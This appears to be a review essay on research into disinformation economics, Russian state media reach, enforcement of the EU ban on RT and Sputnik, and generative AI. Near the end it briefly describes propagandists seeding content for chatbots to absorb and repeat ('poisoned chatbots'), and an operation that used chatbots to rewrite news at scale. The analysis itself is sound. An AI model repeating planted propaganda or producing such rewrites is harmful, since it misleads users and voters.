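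These problems do not greatly affect the finding about Google. If ten of the 61 junk sites with Google advertising were actually respectable, 51 of the remaining 90 would still carry it, or 57%. The problems matter more for a blacklist, which would require a sound judgement about each site.

### Whether such sites still earn advertising income

The closest recent comparison is *Online misinformation pays. Why?*, a study of Europe by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It found Google's display advertising on 48.1% of low-credibility websites and 79.2% of high-credibility ones. The gap is much wider than in 2020, but the two studies used different samples, so Google has not necessarily become stricter. Some low-credibility sites may prefer other networks. Payment data could settle this, but Science Feedback reported in *What our second measurement says about misinformation on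 major platforms in Europe* that its January 2026 requests for data under the Digital Services Act had gone unanswered.

Other advertising networks are available. The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026) describes a joint investigation with the research group CheckFirst that covered January to October 2026. The sites earned money through AdNow, AdsKeeper and MGID, which the investigators linked to Russia, and their operators used fake social media accounts to attract visitors. Those sites did not need a good search ranking or Google's advertising. This weakens Taylor's argument that withdrawing a major service would badly damage such sites, at least when their operators can switch to another service.

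Generative AI has made it cheaper to fill a site with articles. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests from pages of low-quality AI content rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. These requests don't measure revenue, and much of the content is worthless but not disinformation. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated a company that bought legitimate news sites, turned them into AI content farms and claimed 50 million page views a month. The buyer of an old news site may also acquire years of links from other websites, which give it a reputation that would take a long time to build from scratch.

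Google now answers many searches with an AI summary above the usual results. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reported that these summaries bypass the traditional rankings and threaten publishers' income. Petrova also found that the sources they cite fail to support about one claim in nine. A high ranking may therefore bring both junk sites and newspapers fewer visits than it did in 2020. The "GEO" in Flynn and Fischer's title stands for generative engine optimisation, which means adapting pages so that AI systems use or recommend them.

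## Russian state media, covert operations and generative AI

Taylor's comments on Russia and China, many of them about hacking, come mostly from interviews and broadcasts and are much less detailed than her studies of platforms and junk news. The only measurements of Russian state media in the four studies are the 2020 figures on RT's and Sputnik's links and advertising. Other researchers have since estimated the two outlets' audiences, tested the EU's ban on both outlets and assessed the covert sites that spread similar material.

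### What Taylor has said about Russia and China

On 19 May, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Taylor appeared on Chatham House's *War in Ukraine* (2022), a podcast episode about disinformation and cyberattacks in Russia's strategy. Chatham House lists the other guests as Keir Giles, who studies Russian information warfare, and Damian Collins, a Conservative MP who had led a parliamentary inquiry into disinformation. They discussed whom Russia targets, how social networks were shaping the war and what could be done. The episode's premise was that disinformation is a significant part of Russia's strategy. That may well be true even if the disinformation persuades hardly anyone, because governments can spend heavily on propaganda that fails.

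Taylor's most specific remark on the subject appeared in a Daily Express article by Charles Harrison. *Daily Express*, an undated notice of the article from the DNS Research Federation, summarises her as highlighting how Russian disinformation tactics disrupt civil discourse over divisive issues. This involves claiming both that Russian operatives pick subjects on which people already disagree and that they make the disagreement worse. Researchers can check the first claim by reading what Russia-linked accounts post. To test the second, they would need to know how the argument would have gone without those accounts.

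*Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation* (2026), by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, provides good support for the first claim. The reviewer, who examines Britain's terrorism laws for the government, quoted a report that Russia-linked profiles were increasingly reposting the far-right activist Tommy Robinson and provocative anonymous accounts. Most of the content came from within Britain, and the Kremlin had given it a "helpful megaphone".

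The second claim is harder to support with this evidence. If Russian accounts mostly repost British material, the argument was already under way, and they add only the extra audience their reposts reach. If a British activist's post reaches 500,000 people and Russian accounts show it to another 5,000, Russia has joined the argument but probably hasn't changed it much.

The reviewer also argued that emotion mattered more than information in such operations. On this view, Russia wants people in Britain to feel tired and distrustful, China wants to portray Western democracy as a failure, and Iran wants its enemies to feel threatened. An operation may use true stories and sincere opinions, which a fact-checker would have no reason to flag. It would still be an information operation if the people running the accounts hid who they were, although much of what they posted would not be disinformation.

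Taylor has also commented on China. Oxford Information Labs' *BBC World Emily Hong Kong* is an undated notice of her television interview about YouTube's takedowns during the Hong Kong protests. In August 2019, Google had disabled 210 YouTube channels that it said were acting in a coordinated way while uploading videos about the protests. Such a takedown is evidence that the company found connections between the channels, but the number of channels is not a measure of how many people watched them.

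Taylor (2021) discussed China's plans for an alternative internet in *The Disinformation Dragon*, a BBC radio investigation of China's COVID-19 disinformation. This topic is closer to her work on technical standards than to the disinformation campaigns.

Most of the comments on Russia that Oxford Information Labs lists are about cyberattacks. Taylor talked to the Financial Times about ransomware, to Sky about the cyber side of the war in Ukraine, and to the Sunday Times about Britain's need for greater resilience. According to Chatham House, she has also given evidence to Parliament's Defence Committee and its Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. A state may use hacking and disinformation together, but their effects require different evidence. When an attack closes a supermarket's tills, the effect is obvious, but showing that a false story about food shortages had an effect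 requires evidence that people saw it and acted on it.

### Reach, engagement and persuasion

Claims about the success of state media often rely on one of three measures. *Reach* is the number of people who see something, *engagement* is how they visibly respond, such as by sharing or commenting, and *persuasion* is a change in what they believe or do. For example, an RT video might appear in the feeds of 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 comment and 50 change their minds about the war. If most of the comments insult RT, the video has high engagement partly because it failed to persuade. Another video might persuade more people while attracting no comments.

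The Oxford Internet Institute published a study of engagement in June 2020, two months before Taylor's paper on junk news and separately from her work with OXIL. The study found that RT's French coverage of the coronavirus received up to five times as many engagements per article share on Twitter and Facebook as Le Monde's, according to RFE/RL's *COVID-19 Disinformation From Russia, China More Influential Than Domestic News Sources*.

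The headline goes well beyond this result. If people shared RT's articles 100 times, with 50 engagements per share, and Le Monde's 10,000 times, with 10 per share, RT would have five times the engagement per share but only 5,000 engagements in total, compared with Le Monde's 100,000. RT may have a small, enthusiastic following. Neither engagement per share nor total engagement measures influence, because a person who shares an article about the virus may already have agreed with it.

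Automated accounts make follower counts even less reliable. In February 2025 three academics gave evidence to British MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2025). According to a summary of the session by Beyond the Vote, about 39% of RT's followers were likely to be bots, compared with 1.5–2% of the BBC's. At that rate, an RT account with a million followers would have about 610,000 human ones, some of whom would rarely see its posts.

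### How many people visited RT and Sputnik

The best evidence on reach before the invasion comes from Kling, Toepfl and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the website and mobile app audiences of Russia's foreign communication outlets*. They found that from 2019 to 2021, RT's and Sputnik's own websites and apps reached no more than 5% of digital users a month in any of 21 countries. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute, the figures came from Comscore, an analytics company that combines data from panels of internet users with measurements taken on websites' servers.

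In a country with 50 million internet users, 5% would be 2.5 million people, which is not negligible. But 5% was the highest figure, and monthly reach counts someone who opened one article by accident the same as a daily reader. The result also helps in interpreting Taylor's 2020 study, in which RT had the same domain authority as Politico. RT had many links, but its own site and app still had a small audience.

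The 5% does not include people who saw RT on television or social media, or who read its articles elsewhere. The German Marshall Fund's *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* searched for copies of more than 1,500 articles that RT published in 2023, and found identical or nearly identical versions on about 400 domains. Some were mirror sites, which duplicate a website at a different address, while others posed as local newspapers or were ostensibly about spirituality or men's interests. Some credited RT and others appeared to hide the source, so some readers may not have known they were reading RT's work. The number of domains doesn't show how many people read the copies, since some may have had hardly any readers.

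### What the European ban achieved

The EU and the UK banned the distribution of RT's and Sputnik's content in 2022, including through their websites and apps. In *Holding the line* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested how well internet providers in six EU countries were enforcing the EU's sanctions three years later. Its analysts tested 58 domains belonging to 26 sanctioned outlets on the three largest providers in each country, for a total of 1,044 tests. The providers blocked access in 247 of them, or 24%.

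| Country | Domains that each of the three largest providers blocked, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 |
| France | 14 to 28 |
| Italy | More than two-thirds at one provider, none at the other two |
| Czech Republic | 17 at the strictest provider |
| Poland | Fewer than 10 |
| Slovakia | None |

The tests concerned the domain name system, Taylor's original field. When someone in Germany types "rt.com", her computer asks a server called a *resolver* for the site's numerical address. Her internet provider usually runs the resolver and can enforce the ban by refusing to supply the address. But her phone or browser may instead use a Google or Cloudflare resolver, which may supply it. ISD tried the Russian news site Lenta five times through one German provider without specifying a resolver. Three requests went to the provider's own resolver, which blocked them. The other two went to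 a resolver owned by a Russian company and succeeded.

ISD attributed much of the inconsistency to how the EU runs the ban. The European Commission names the sanctioned outlets but not all their domains, so each provider has to work out which addresses to block. Nine of the 18 providers blocked rt.com, but only one blocked sputnikglobe.com. Slovakia had a different problem, because the temporary power its authorities used to block four pro-Russian sites in March 2022 expired that September.

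ISD estimated traffic with Semrush, the company whose link scores Taylor's team had used, and found that most of the 58 domains had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month across the six countries. The largest audiences were in Germany, where five domains had more than 50,000 visitors each and three of those had hundreds of thousands. No domain had more than 30,000 visitors from Italy, although two of Italy's three largest providers blocked none of the domains.

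Germany blocked the most domains but also had the most visitors, and differences in demand probably explain this better than differences in enforcement. ISD's list included Lenta and RIA, which publish in Russian, and Germany has a large Russian-speaking population. Some of the German visitors may therefore have been reading the Russian press in their own language rather than propaganda written for Germans. Even 800,000 visitors would be only about 1% of Germany's population.

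On half of the sites, the average visit lasted more than five minutes, compared with about two minutes for leading American newspaper sites in 2020. Part of the difference is due to live television channels, which people watch for longer, but the long visits also suggest that some outlets have a small, committed audience.

ISD considered the low blocking rate a clear failure of enforcement, which is a fair judgement of the providers. The rate is weaker evidence that the ban failed to reduce the outlets' audience, because the audit did not compare traffic before and after the ban. A partial block may deter casual readers, who will not change their settings to read one article, but have little effect on committed ones.

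The ban was also supposed to keep the outlets' content off social media. In May 2025 ISD found about 49,100 posts on X that linked to sanctioned domains, from about 2,450 accounts, an average of 20 posts each. Some anonymous accounts only reposted articles from sanctioned media. RT's sites received 74% of the mentions, and its English and Spanish sites were shared the most, so it is unclear how many of these posts were meant for readers in the six countries.

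This part of the audit covered only X. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that Russian state media had already declined on both platforms by early 2023 (Looft, 2023, *One year in, how pro-Russia online campaigns evolved*, ABC News). Meta was reporting the results of its own crackdown and had an interest in presenting it as a success.

### Covert networks

After the bans, the Kremlin relied more on sites and accounts that hid their origin. Researchers led by the University of Manchester studied five outlets with confirmed Kremlin sponsorship around the 2024 European elections. They found a network of websites and social media accounts that imitated local news providers and spread stories in line with Russia's aims. They concluded that, despite significant investment, the attempts to influence Western media and public opinion were largely failing.

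One likely reason is that a new site posing as a local newspaper lacks RT's recognised name and years of links, and its owners may have to abandon it once somebody exposes it. Meta's report also described the covert pro-Russian networks' efforts to maintain their reach as crude.

The Manchester conclusion is still a judgement, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure the effects of such operations. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, says the lack of an established framework makes it hard for officials to decide which incidents deserve a response. An operation might frighten a small community without changing national opinion, and a study of voters in general would probably miss that effect.

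British MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee are more alarmed. Their final report, also called *Disinformation diplomacy*, says foreign information manipulation is increasingly recognised as an "existential threat" to democratic societies. It urges the government to spend more on the Foreign Office unit that deals with such threats. The Manchester findings make "existential" hard to justify as a description of what Russia's covert sites have achieved so far, though a government may be right to prepare in case one operation succeeds even if most fail, particularly before a close election.

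### Generative AI

Generative AI plays little part in Taylor's documented work on disinformation. The four studies came out before the public had tools such as ChatGPT, and Taylor is not known for a position on how such tools affect disinformation. According to Chatham House, her team has advised the government on Britain's AI standards strategy, but that work concerns technical standards.

Other researchers have studied how states use these tools. Their work bears on whether AI makes disinformation cheaper, more plentiful, more realistic or harder to detect, and whether it reduces people's trust in what they read.

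A Russian operation known as CopyCop targeted Britain around the 2024 general election. According to The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, its operators pasted real news stories into chatbots and had them rewritten to suit the operation's aims. This let them produce large numbers of articles with little effort. But many still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot, so they were easy to detect and attracted little engagement. Some reached tens of thousands of people, but only after Russian media influencers shared them with their existing audiences.

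*Putin is weaponising AI to target Brits with disinformation campaign* (2025), a notice from the British defence institute RUSI, confirms that Russian operations already use generative AI. It mentions Doppelgänger, a campaign that used AI-generated articles to imitate legitimate Western news outlets. RUSI said the campaign aimed to erode trust, which does not show that trust fell.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay were sceptical of predictions that AI would wreck the 2023 and 2024 elections. They compared those predictions with what happened in countries such as the United States and Brazil. Their evidence is now two years old, and AI tools have improved a great deal. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) noted that the tools had already evolved rapidly since the 2024 elections.

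The "poisoned chatbots" in Stockwell's title are a newer worry. A propagandist can publish material in the hope that chatbots will absorb it and repeat it to their users, instead of trying to attract readers directly. The risk is probably greatest where few reliable pages cover a subject, as with the data voids in Google Search, because a chatbot asked about an obscure false story may find little except the sites that invented it.

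Experiments on persuasion are more worrying, because conversational AI can be as persuasive as humans, or more so. In principle, a state could now use it to argue its case to every voter, more persuasively than anyone most campaigns can hire.

It would first have to get people to talk to the advocate. Experiments of this kind provide the AI with a human audience, which CopyCop's operators struggled to find.
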